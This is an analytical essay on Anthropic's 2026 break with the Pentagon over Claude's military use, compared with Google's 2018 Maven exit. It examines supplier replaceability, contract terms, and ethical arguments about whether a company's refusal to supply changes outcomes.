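| | Google, 2018–2019 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes at the time of the break | Several technology companies, and more than a dozen defence firms that offered to take over | No other frontier model publicly known on classified networks; three rival companies in talks |
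| Depth of integration | Shallow: early detection models that many analysts ignored | Deep: prompts, workflows and users' habits, in a system at the centre of a war |
| Supply after the break | About nine months | About seven months |
| Replacement time | No known gap for the existing models; payments for new ones from July 2019 | Roughly four to seven months to move Maven, with Claude still available |
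| Known loss of quality | None documented | None documented |

The range for Maven in 2026 comes from conflicting accounts. By Stanley's estimate, the move is unlikely to have begun before late April, two months after the break. According to Michael, it was over by about July, four to five months after the break, but according to the BBC's sources, some users were still on Claude in late September, about seven months after it.

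These figures measure how long the Pentagon took to change models. It may have spent almost no time without one, because Claude stayed until the others were in place. The military may therefore have lost very little, even though the migration was slow.

A harder refusal could have had a larger effect. If Anthropic had been able to cut off Claude on 27 February and had done so, Maven's operations in Iran could not, by Stanley's estimate, have begun to move to another model until after the middle of April. The 38 days in which he counted 13,000 targets would probably have been over by then. The United States would still have carried out many of those strikes, because it would have had the map, the detection models and its list of sites. But planners would have had less help with documents and analysis, so they would either have struck fewer targets or checked them less carefully.

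In February, then, Anthropic was almost impossible to replace within a month or two but quite replaceable within a year. In the simple model of supplier numbers, the Pentagon had one able supplier when the dispute began. By October, if Sankar's list is accurate, it was using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. More companies wanted to join them. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported in April that generals, commanders and investors had begun calling small AI start-ups. Those calls would not necessarily lead to contracts, and a small start-up could not necessarily match Claude, but the reaction resembles the one in 2018, when defence firms hurried to offer the Pentagon a replacement for Google.

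The Pentagon was also partly responsible for its dependence on a single model. Maven's founders had often given the same task to several companies, which made any one maker of detection models easy to drop, but the department did not do this with language models. Michael called this a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the model could also have fallen behind its competitors. He promised that the department would "never again" depend on a single model.

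Open-weight models would take that precaution further. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes an arrangement in which US agencies run customised versions of its Nemotron models through Palantir, on their own machines, and keep the resulting weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that later objected to some use could stop providing new versions, but it could not take back the weights. The Maven team similarly kept using Google's detection models in 2019, after Google had left. If the Pentagon keeps several closed models on its classified networks and an open-weight one in reserve, the next company to refuse a term will have less bargaining power than Anthropic had in February 2026.

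## What changes when a different company supplies the work

A company's refusal can change more than who supplies the work, though skeptics often say otherwise. Two companies with equally good software can allow the military different uses of it, and one may be much harder to replace than the other. The skeptics may be nearly right about the quality of today's language models. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), users prefer the best provider's model to lower-ranked ones only about six times in ten.

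### How equally capable suppliers differ

Suppose two companies offer the Pentagon language models that analyse documents equally well. One contract forbids using the model to analyse Americans' location data that the government has bought from brokers, and the other allows any lawful use. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the government can legally buy such data and feed it to an AI system. The Pentagon could therefore use the second model to analyse this data, which the first contract forbids.

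A filter built into the model can be stronger than a contract clause because it can block a request immediately. If the Pentagon breaks a clause, the company can usually only complain afterwards. But a filter offers little protection if the company has promised to change it whenever the Pentagon asks.

Google's engineers had not expected to work for a defence contractor, and their protest is the main reason the public learned about Maven in 2018. A company that has always sold to armies mostly hires people who accept that, so its staff are less likely to protest or leak information.

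Outsiders can see few of these differences because companies rarely publish their military contracts. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet had to sue to obtain.

The buyer may also depend more on one supplier than it would on another. That dependence gives the supplier bargaining power, which it can use to insist on limits to how its technology is used, as Anthropic tried to do, or to charge more and avoid competition.

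### Palantir as the only supplier

A Maven veteran said the project "brought Palantir back to life" in 2018 and the years just after. By May 2023 the Pentagon had certified Palantir as the only suitable supplier of the Maven Smart System (MSS).

Officials explained in a redacted notice, which Poulson found, that competing systems had too few connections to military data and would have needed "dozens, if not hundreds" of additional integrations. An integration is the software that lets a platform read one data source, such as a radar feed or a database of known sites.

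That reason was probably sound, and it gets stronger each time Palantir connects another source. Central Command's version of MSS drew on 179 sources in 2024. If a rival needed two weeks of one engineer's time to connect each source, which is only a guess, connecting them all would take that engineer almost seven years. A team could do it faster, but the Pentagon would be paying for connections it already had. This dependence on a supplier that has become expensive to replace is called lock-in, and it can develop without anyone planning it.

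The Pentagon has kept buying from Palantir without competition. In January 2026 the Army ordered up to $3.2 million of MSS this way because the government believed only one company could provide it, according to the contract-tracking site HigherGov. Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026) cites data showing that Palantir has received $3.2 billion in contract obligations since 2024, roughly half of it without competition. Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, then committed up to $243.9 million more for Palantir software until March 2027. Agencies may skip a competition for reasons such as urgency or national security, but Feinberg's memo mentions none of them.

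Feinberg's earlier order to make MSS a programme of record strengthened Palantir's position further. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official said that if MSS became the main platform through which commanders direct their forces, "That would lock them in for a decade." The number of users has grown a great deal since then. The Pentagon took months to replace Claude inside MSS, and to replace MSS itself, it would have to rebuild the integrations and retrain more than 100,000 users.

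The choice of supplier may also affect which safety features MSS has. Palantir added a check for outdated intelligence only after the strike on the school in Minab. A more cautious supplier might have built one earlier without waiting for the military to ask, while a less careful one might never have built it. Outsiders can't easily judge this, because Palantir referred DefenseScoop's questions about Maven to the Pentagon, which said little.

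### Did Google's exit put Palantir there?

Google's exit helped Palantir, but it probably wasn't the main cause of the company's present position.

The best evidence that Google's departure helped Palantir is that Drew Cukor visited Palantir after Google decided to leave. If Google had stayed and built the interface he wanted, Palantir might not have had a chance to win the work.

On the other hand, the two companies mainly worked on different layers, and Cukor already knew Palantir's software. Kraus writes that he began working with several organisations on a platform in 2018, when Google was still under contract. Since the Maven team often gave several companies the same task, it might well have tried Palantir's platform even if Google had stayed.

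Google might not have lasted as the platform's supplier even if it had renewed its contract. By 2020 the Army was testing the Maven Smart System for targeting, which would have been hard to reconcile with Google's June 2018 pledge against weapons work. But Google wrote that pledge in response to the protest, so without the protest it might have gone on to build targeting software.

Any company that connected its platform to hundreds of military data sources would have become hard to remove, so the lock-in has little to do with Google's 2018 decision to leave. That decision may have determined which company it was, and the Pentagon chose to keep buying from that company without competition.

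### The terms of 2026

In a memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) notes that Hegseth also wanted models free from "usage policy constraints", which could cover technical filters as well as contract clauses. All the frontier companies therefore faced the same demand in negotiations. Suppliers' limits were already unusual. Jerry McGinn, a procurement expert, told Michigan Public that contractors don't usually tell the Pentagon how to use their products.

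The table compares the terms as far as they are public. Anthropic's row describes its 2025 contract, since it refused the 2026 version.

| Company | Limits on use | Who can change the safety filters | Can the company veto a lawful use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans; no autonomous weapons without a human making the decision | Anthropic ran them, perhaps without a contractual right to | Yes, for the two excluded uses |
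| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with limits that refer to existing law and policy, and a later clause on domestic surveillance | OpenAI, by its own account | Not in the published clauses, though its filters may block a request |
| Google | Any lawful purpose, with a statement that the system "should not be used for" the same two purposes without appropriate human oversight | Google, which must adjust them at the government's request | No |
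| xAI | Any lawful use; no other limits published | Not published | Not published |

The account of Anthropic's contract comes mainly from *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the commentator Zvi (2026), who relied partly on private sources. He writes that Claude Gov, the version of Claude built for classified networks, could refuse requests, and that separate programs monitored what users asked. Anthropic had also published a "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have. But Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that the company said its military models were not necessarily trained on this document. The contract therefore set the limit that mattered for the two disputed uses.

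OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two red lines as Anthropic and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. The company says the agreement has more safeguards than Anthropic's. However, the published clauses are weaker than the red lines. The weapons clause, for example, bars the model from independently directing an autonomous weapon only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

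Tillipman thinks the main difference between the two companies is who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI's limits refer to laws and policies that the Pentagon applies, so in practice the Pentagon decides first whether a use is allowed. OpenAI replies that its contract fixes those laws and policies as they stood when it signed. If so, the limits would stay the same even if the Pentagon later loosened its policy on autonomous weapons, but Zvi reports that almost all the legal opinions he saw rejected this reading of the contract.

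OpenAI renegotiated with the Pentagon after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. On 2 March it announced a clause barring the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from brokers. OpenAI also said that military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services.

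This is a real gain if both sides apply the clause in good faith. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom Zvi quotes, said that the ban on using commercial data goes beyond current law, but he also imagined how a hostile Pentagon lawyer would get around it. Surveillance law defines "surveillance" as intercepting communications, so the lawyer could argue that searching purchased records does not count. The lawyer could also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring", which the clause also forbids, mean only watching someone over time, so a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a flight would be neither. Tillipman adds that the word "intentionally" may exempt information about Americans that turns up while the model is doing something else.

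Google signed its Pentagon AI deal in late April. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes clauses obtained by The Information. In them, the parties agree that neither mass surveillance at home nor autonomous weapons without proper human control are an intended or acceptable use of the system. But Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that a Google spokesperson nevertheless said the company remained committed to both limits.

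Experts who have compared the two deals consider Google's weaker. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to have some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance and that Google had none. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's deal "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that the rest might undermine the guarantee. The ranking is provisional until the full texts are public, but nobody has offered a good reason to reverse it.

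The filters are the best reason to think OpenAI's position differs in practice. The company says it runs them itself, deploys its models only through the cloud and has security-cleared engineers working with the military. But *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even if OpenAI did reject the clause, it is unclear what happens when a filter blocks a lawful use, because the contract also permits all lawful purposes.

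Much less is known about xAI. It had accepted "lawful" use by late February, before Anthropic's deadline. The Intercept found a section headed "System Oversight", its text fully redacted, in OpenAI's February amendment, but no such section in the released papers for Google or xAI. This doesn't show that those companies have no oversight, since the government has not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

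### Did Anthropic's refusal help or hurt?

The refusal probably improved OpenAI's terms a little and had no visible effect on Google's or xAI's.

OpenAI added the surveillance clause because of a backlash that would hardly have happened without Anthropic's dispute. The people who signed the open letter were supporting Anthropic, and the boycott helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. Anthropic may also have shifted the Pentagon's position before OpenAI signed. A source told Bloomberg Government (*OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*) that officials had offered Anthropic terms that week with some of its own proposed language on surveillance and autonomy. That may have made it easier for them to offer OpenAI something similar.

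Anthropic's refusal may have hurt the other companies' terms, partly because OpenAI made its deal so quickly. Zvi says the talks began on the Wednesday before the Friday signing, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called the deal rushed. With more time, OpenAI might have found the gaps in the wording before signing. The punishment of Anthropic may also have made other companies more cautious, since, as Nolan notes, Google can now argue that refusing the clause carries legal and business risks.

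By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon as well as Google, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). With that many suppliers, it had little reason to make concessions to any of them.

Hegseth had demanded "any lawful use" in January, before the break with Anthropic, and OpenAI, Google and xAI had all accepted lawful use in some form by 27 February. If Anthropic had signed, the others would probably have accepted much the same terms, and OpenAI would have faced less pressure to amend its own. Anthropic's two exclusions disappeared from the classified networks, as they would have if it had signed.

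### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people in an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave, but the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go, which leaves fewer people to complain. Hirschman also saw that people who leave an organisation may still be affected by what it does. A parent who moves a child out of a bad state school still lives among the people it educates, and an engineer who leaves a military project still lives with what the military does.

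A company that stays with the Pentagon gets some chances to influence it. Under their 2025 contracts, all four frontier companies are to advise on the department's AI strategy and forecast risks from future models. One document has Google leading seminars on "responsible AI". If OpenAI's account is correct, the company got the Pentagon to drop the clause on minimal refusals, which it could not have done from outside.

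Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared the two strategies mathematically in "Exit versus Voice" (2022). In their model, companies can use a dirty production method that harms others or a clean one that costs more. Some people care a little about the harm. They can use exit, by selling their shares or boycotting the product, or voice, by voting as shareholders on whether the company becomes clean.

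Exit is weak in this model because people who don't care about the harm buy the shares that others sell, which limits the fall in the price. Voice is stronger because each shareholder pays only a tiny part of the cost. In a simplified version, a shareholder votes for clean production roughly when

λ(h − c) > s × c

where h is the harm avoided, c is the cost of becoming clean, s is the fraction of the company the shareholder owns, and λ is the weight the shareholder gives to other people's welfare. Suppose the harm is $100 million, the cost is $60 million, and a shareholder with a millionth of the company gives others' welfare a weight of only 1 percent. The left side is $400,000 and the right side is $60, so the shareholder votes for clean production. If most shareholders are like this one, voice achieves the best outcome for society. If most are purely selfish, exit works better than voice,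 though neither usually achieves the best outcome.

The result about exit applies quite well to military AI, where willing companies take the place of the investors who buy the shares. The result about voice depends on assumptions that fail here: that shareholders can see the harm, that their vote binds the company, and that most of them care at least slightly. A supplier can advise the Pentagon but has no vote on what it does. Citizens do have votes, but they act through Congress, which Axios described in April 2026 as far from passing limits on military AI. If the Pentagon doesn't want limits at all, the situation is closer to the model's case of a selfish majority, where exit is the better strategy.

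Staying could still be useful, because persuasion can work without a vote. But anyone who cites the model in favour of staying has to explain what replaces the vote.

### Can a supplier see what it would object to?

A company also has to know about a use before it can object, which is difficult on a classified network. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court hearing one of Anthropic's cases, asked whether the company could affect its models before or after delivering them. Anthropic answered that once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, the company had no visibility into it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Zvi's report that Anthropic engineers working with the military could monitor queries. Perhaps a few cleared engineers saw some queries while the company as a whole saw none. When Bloomberg asked Dario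 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools were used in the Minab strike, he said he did not know.

Anthropic had reason to stress how little control it had, because it was defending itself against the charge that it might sabotage its own software. It did keep some influence through future versions, since the Pentagon relied on it for regular updates to Claude, as the judges noted in an order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). A supplier can withhold the next version, but that would not stop a strike planned with the current one.

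OpenAI says its arrangement solves this because its own filters and cleared staff let it check that the Pentagon respects the red lines. That would be an important advantage, but outsiders can't confirm it. Staff who saw a violation would also have trouble telling colleagues or the public about classified work, and Google's staff got their influence in 2018 from publicity. Altman told OpenAI employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions."

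A company may not be able to leave in the middle of a war. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told commanders to stop using it. If so, threatening to leave would have given Anthropic little extra influence when its objections mattered most.

Some people think a supplier should have no such power. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems and then keep a "private veto" over lawful operations. Abiri is much more sympathetic to Anthropic but agrees that such questions should not depend on one chief executive's courage, and wants legislatures and treaties to settle them. Thayer's argument is strongest where public law already sets clear limits. Where the law has a gap, as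 it does for data bought from brokers, removing the supplier's limit leaves the decision to officials.

### How long Google stayed away

A company's refusal can also be temporary. Google published its pledge against AI for weapons in June 2018 and removed it in February 2025. In July 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the Pentagon, and the classified deal followed in April 2026, about seven years after its Maven contract ended.

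The gap may have been shorter for work like Google's original task. Poulson reported in 2023 that Google had won a small contract to sell the Pentagon and the Army National Guard machine learning for "processing aerial imagery". It is unclear what the military used it for, so the contract may not have broken the pledge, but that description also fits much of Google's work on Maven.

The protesters had changed Google's policy but gained no lasting control over it. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs across the industry have also weakened workers' bargaining power. About a thousand employees signed the letter against the 2026 deal, compared with more than 4,000 in 2018, and a Google DeepMind researcher said that many staff did not know the deal existed.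 This time, management could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already signed.

Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. It can still refuse a project whose purpose is clear at the start, but under its classified contract it cannot veto a lawful use that the Pentagon thinks of later. The DeepMind researcher considers current language models too slow and too large to run inside a drone, and is more worried that the permissive terms will still apply when better models arrive.

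## The argument that refusing is pointless because someone else will do it

When Google employees objected to the classified Pentagon deal in 2026, their managers could reply that OpenAI and xAI had already signed. Politicians defend arms sales in much the same way. Set out in premises, the argument is:

1. If this company refuses, another will do the work.
2. The outcome will then be the same.
3. A refusal is worthwhile only if it makes the outcome better, and supplying is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.

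Therefore, refusing has no moral point.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. Many people reject the third premise because they think a company should keep its integrity or avoid complicity even when doing so doesn't change the outcome. The other two are factual claims, and if either is false, the argument fails even for someone who cares only about outcomes.

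### Glover's weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover pointed out that the same reasoning would excuse working as a hired killer or as chief torturer for the South African police, since somebody will always take those jobs.

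One response is to reject the idea that only outcomes matter, but Glover kept that idea. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on the paper, says he held that an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference. He thought people who use this excuse often leave out some of the consequences.

A scientist who takes a weapons job because someone else would take it anyway has not considered what each candidate would do without it. A scientist who cares about being useful can turn the job down and look for more valuable research, which a rival who cares less about usefulness is less likely to do. The weapons laboratory fills the job either way, but other research gets a more useful scientist if the conscientious candidate refuses.

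A scientist who refuses a weapons research job on principle also slightly lowers the standing of such work among colleagues. If the scientist took the job, the rival who missed out would probably just complain about the shortage of posts. Refusing also lets the scientist campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite.

Glover also considered taking the job and working just fast enough to keep it. He doubted this was wise, because people who constantly deceive others at work find it hard not to do the same in the rest of their lives.

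He also admitted that these side effects aren't always enough to justify refusing. People notice when someone as famous as Bertrand Russell refuses, but an unknown scientist with a large family and no other offers may influence nobody and do no useful research elsewhere. In that case, taking the job could have better consequences overall.

Glover didn't think it helped to answer "someone else will do it" with the common question "what if everyone did that?" The answer depends on how one describes the act, and a fair description of a scientist's choice to take a job has to include the fact that an equally qualified person will take it otherwise. With that fact included, asking about everyone gives the same answer as asking about one person. Leaving out what others will do can lead to disastrous advice. A country in a balance of terror might reason that everyone ought to disarm, do so alone,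 and be destroyed.

### Small differences and no difference

Suppliers sometimes say instead that their part is too small to matter. At least 21 companies helped develop the Maven Smart System, so many of them could have said this.

Glover answered with a story in which a hundred armed bandits enter a village and each takes the lunch of one of a hundred villagers. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody can notice the loss of one. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for a share of the total harm, and he called this the principle of divisibility.

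The principle applies where harm comes in degrees, but not where there is a sharp cut-off. In an election, for example, one more vote for a candidate who is already winning changes nothing. A detection model's accuracy comes in degrees, so a company that supplies a twentieth of the improvement can't treat its share as zero.

But this doesn't help much against the claim that someone else will do it. If a hundred more bandits are waiting outside the village to steal beans, one bandit who stays at home doesn't prevent any theft. Similarly, even if a company's part isn't negligible, the company may be right that a rival would have supplied it.

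### MacAskill's engineer

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) used this idea to argue that people who want to do good should often take well-paid jobs, even some in industries that do harm, and give much of their pay to charity.

MacAskill imagines a graduate called Sophie who could work as a doctor for a charity and save ten lives a week. If the person who would otherwise have the job would save nine, Sophie makes a difference of only one life a week. He then applies the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she takes a job someone else would have taken, and the company would probably have emitted at least as much carbon dioxide without her. Her work therefore leaves nobody worse off, and some people benefit from her donations. If the world's worst-off people knew this, he says, they would ask her to take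 the job.

One objection is that we may not harm some people to help others, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to give that patient's organs to five. MacAskill replies that the people harmed by a worker in a replaceable job sometimes lose nothing, because they would have suffered the same harm anyway. This reply doesn't apply when the worker harms different people than the replacement would have. His example is a trader whose speculation in wheat hurts the poor. He thinks that job can still be the better choice if the harm is an unintended side effect and the trader either does less harm than a replacement would or does far more good with the money.

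Military AI resembles the trader's case more than the engineer's. Two detection models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, so replacing one with the other could change which people a drone crew wrongly takes for fighters. If it did, the supplier couldn't say that its model left nobody worse off, even with the same number of mistakes.

MacAskill also considers integrity, using the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of George, who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If George refuses, a keener replacement will take the job. MacAskill grants that George has a strong reason to refuse, but thinks many people have no such commitment or have misunderstood their own. A climate campaigner who hates oil companies might do more against climate change by working for one and giving the money away. Friedrich Engels similarly worked in a job he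 hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research.

In all these examples, the person does some good that the replacement wouldn't have done. Engels funded Marx, and Oskar Schindler, whom MacAskill also cites, ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than someone else would have and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Replaceability reduces the harm of taking a job, but it gives nobody a reason to take it. A company that uses MacAskill's argument has to name some good it would do that its replacement wouldn't, and profit for its shareholders would hardly count. It could say that it would insist on better safeguards than its rivals, but that would contradict the claim that the outcome is the same whoever does the work.

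Judging people's impact by subtracting what a replacement would have done also gives the most talented people the strongest reason to refuse harmful work. A charity wants the best doctor because that doctor might save ten lives where a replacement would save nine. By the same reasoning, if the work is harmful, the best engineer adds the most harm. This matters in Google's case because Drew Cukor wanted the company for Maven, believing it was the best in the world.

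### How many jobs one refusal removes

Sophie's story assumes that when one person turns down a job, exactly one other person fills it. Standard economics predicts something less tidy. When a worker joins a field, wages there fall very slightly. Employers respond by hiring a few more people, and some existing workers leave for better pay elsewhere. The number of extra jobs that result from one new worker is roughly

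d / (d + s)

where d is the number of extra people employers would hire if the wage fell by a small amount, and s is the number of workers who would leave. If employers would hire 30 more people and 70 workers would leave, one new worker adds 0.3 of a job on average.

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours worked through this model in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* The result lies between zero and one, and is a half when employers and workers respond equally strongly. It is close to zero in professions where licences fix the number of jobs, and close to one for specialised employers that can't find enough suitable people.

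The same fraction applies to people who stay away. If that fraction is one half and 50 engineers refuse military work, the field ends up with about 25 fewer engineers.

One person's decision usually doesn't change how many people an industry employs, but it can. If losing 1,000 engineers would make employers change their plans, some departure must trigger that change, and nobody knows in advance which one. Each departure therefore has, on average, about a thousandth of the total effect.

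Contracts can work the same way. Suppose the Pentagon would drop a planned tool once its cost had risen by $10 million, and one company's refusal adds $1 million. If the increase before the refusal is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $10 million, the refusal has a one-in-ten chance of ending the tool. Nine times out of ten the Pentagon goes ahead anyway, which is one reason a refusal can look pointless afterwards.

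Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, adds that some firms, such as the trading firm Jane Street, hire everyone who is good enough. If a good candidate turns down a job there, the firm is one person short. Paul Christiano replied under the post that such a firm still has to set a hiring standard, which will fall a little when people leave the industry. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, commented that in a textbook job market one extra worker adds roughly 0.2 to 0.8 of a job.

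A company's refusal to sell can also matter through its effect on prices. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, discusses politicians who defend weapons sales to brutal governments by saying that another country would sell the weapons anyway. When riot police in Hong Kong used British-made tear gas on protesters in 2014, Philip Hammond, the British foreign secretary, said that the police could have bought it from the US. Christensen notes that an extra seller may push prices down, which lets the buyer afford more. A seller who leaves may push prices up. A government with a fixed $100 million can buy 100 units at $1 million each, but only 95 if the price rises by 5 percent.

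This effect was probably weak for Maven, because the Pentagon's budget for it kept growing and a few suppliers knowingly worked at a loss.

Christensen also distinguishes what turns out to be true from what a seller had reason to believe. If the evidence suggests that nobody else offers a weapon on the same terms, selling it is wrong, even if it later emerges that others were offering it and the sale made no difference. The distinction matters in Anthropic's case because, if the company had signed in February 2026 on the grounds that "someone else will do it", it would have been betting that its rivals would do something they had not yet done.

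### What the substitute would have done instead

Even if a rival takes over at once, at the same price and with equally good work, refusing can still change the outcome, because the rival's engineers would otherwise have been doing something else.

When someone turns down a job, the person who takes it instead leaves another job, which someone else fills, leaving a third job open, and so on. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the Iteration Effect. A simple analysis compares a worker only with their direct replacement, while Todd's fuller analysis counts the effect of each step in the chain.

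Imagine that one company refuses a military project and a rival moves 50 engineers onto it for a year. The military gets exactly the same product. But the rival's other project loses 50 engineers, and the company that refused has 50 engineers free for something new. If F is the value to society of what the freed engineers now do, and D is the value of the work the rival's engineers no longer do, then:

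effect of the refusal = F − D

All the values in the table are invented, including the $10 million for the work the freed engineers do. A negative value means the work does more harm than good.

| What the rival's 50 engineers stop working on | D | Effect of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Software that helps hospitals read scans | $30 million | −$20 million |
| An advertising tool | $10 million | 0 |
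| A surveillance system for a government that jails its critics | −$40 million | +$50 million |

Even if the military ends up with the same product, a refusal can be harmful, neutral or very good. Its effect is zero only if the new work happens to be worth as much as the work it displaced.

The rival may then hire people to fill the 50 empty posts, but this only changes which projects are short of engineers. Suppose it fills half of the posts with engineers from other firms, those firms fill half of their own gaps the same way, and so on. The rival is left with 25 empty posts, the next firms with 12 or 13, the next with about six, and the total is still 50.

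The effects of a long chain are unpredictable, but treating them as zero is sensible only when nothing is known about the substitute, and often something is known. Classified work needs people with security clearances, and a company that needs them quickly will probably take some from its other military projects. The military can therefore lose something even when the disputed product still gets built. Palantir's engineers spent part of 2026 rebuilding software around new models after Anthropic's refusal. Otherwise they would presumably have been building something else, quite possibly also for the military.

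Nobody has reported what Microsoft's or Clarifai's engineers would have built if they had not been working on Maven. Diverting them from other work might make Google's refusal look better or worse, and there is no good reason to assume that these effects cancel out.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours once relied much more heavily on replaceability. An early article, *The replaceability effect*, discussed people who become investment bankers to give the money away. It argued that a banker does some harm, but much less than it first seems, because plenty of others want the job. It also dismissed the worry that taking the job would send a signal to others, because only a "messianic figure" has that much influence.

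In 2015 Todd published a retraction of sorts, *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*. He warned readers not to ignore the direct harm of a job just because someone else would do it. Replaceability shows that a worker's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. If the true impact is half as large as it looks, Todd wrote, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm."

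He gave several reasons why the reduction might be modest. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary, the first choice may be much better than the second, and the substitute would have done something else with the time. He apologised because 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. His comment under Kuhn's post, by contrast, denied that the organisation had ever said anything like this.

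A later article, *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job in order to do more good?*, goes further and advises against almost any career that directly causes serious harm, even for people who expect that someone else would take the job if they didn't. Such a job can damage their reputation and character, and can make it more acceptable for others to do the same. As a rough rule, the article suggests that the benefits should be about 100 times the harms before they plausibly outweigh the moral objections.

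None of this refutes the argument, but some of its best-informed supporters tried to apply it to real decisions and found that they usually couldn't estimate the number it depends on. An executive who says a rival would "just do it anyway" is making the same estimate, often with a contract at stake.

### If refusing changes nothing, neither does supplying

In the 2015 article, Todd also warned against the opposite mistake of people turning down useful jobs because they think someone else would do them equally well. The two mistakes have the same structure. The counterfactual impact of supplying is the outcome if the company supplies minus the outcome if it refuses, and the impact of refusing is the reverse, so if one is zero, the other is too.

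A company contradicts itself if it tells critics that refusing would be pointless because rivals would step in, but tells its staff that the country's defence depends on their work. If rivals would provide the same thing, the main effect of supplying it is that this company gets paid instead of another.

Opponents of military work have to be consistent too. If they argue that Google's exit would protect civilians abroad without hurting American soldiers, because other firms would fill the gap, they need to explain why those firms' work would serve soldiers equally well yet do less harm to civilians.

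The two claims are compatible if they refer to different times. In March 2026, Claude was important to American forces in Iran and the Pentagon had nothing ready to replace it. By October, the Pentagon had several substitutes. Dario Amodei could reasonably worry about troops losing the model mid-war, and Shyam Sankar could reasonably say months later that the military had managed without it.

A company can also say without contradiction that the work is vital and that the company itself is replaceable. An army needs food, for example, but not any particular baker. A company that means this can take pride in useful work, but can't claim that national defence would suffer if it stopped.

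Or the company may mean that others could replace it, but only with something worse. Many executives probably mean this, and it may well be true. But then refusing would change the outcome, so the company can no longer call it pointless. It has to argue instead that its better product does more good than harm, as its critics wanted it to do from the start.

The argument still fails if the company is unsure whether someone else will do the work. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that no substitute will appear, in which case the military would lose something worth $1 billion. The company can honestly say that it is probably replaceable and that its help is worth $50 million on average. But someone who thinks the same capability does $1 billion of harm can use the same evidence to say that refusing is worth $50 million.

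### From one worker to a company

MacAskill and 80,000 Hours were writing about individuals choosing a job. For a company, parts of the argument are weaker.

A frontier AI company is often harder to replace than a worker, because few other companies can do what it does, while a large employer can often choose among many qualified applicants. When one Google engineer replaces another, Google's contract, filters and policies stay in place, but replacing Google with another company may give the military a different contract and staff who are less likely to object.

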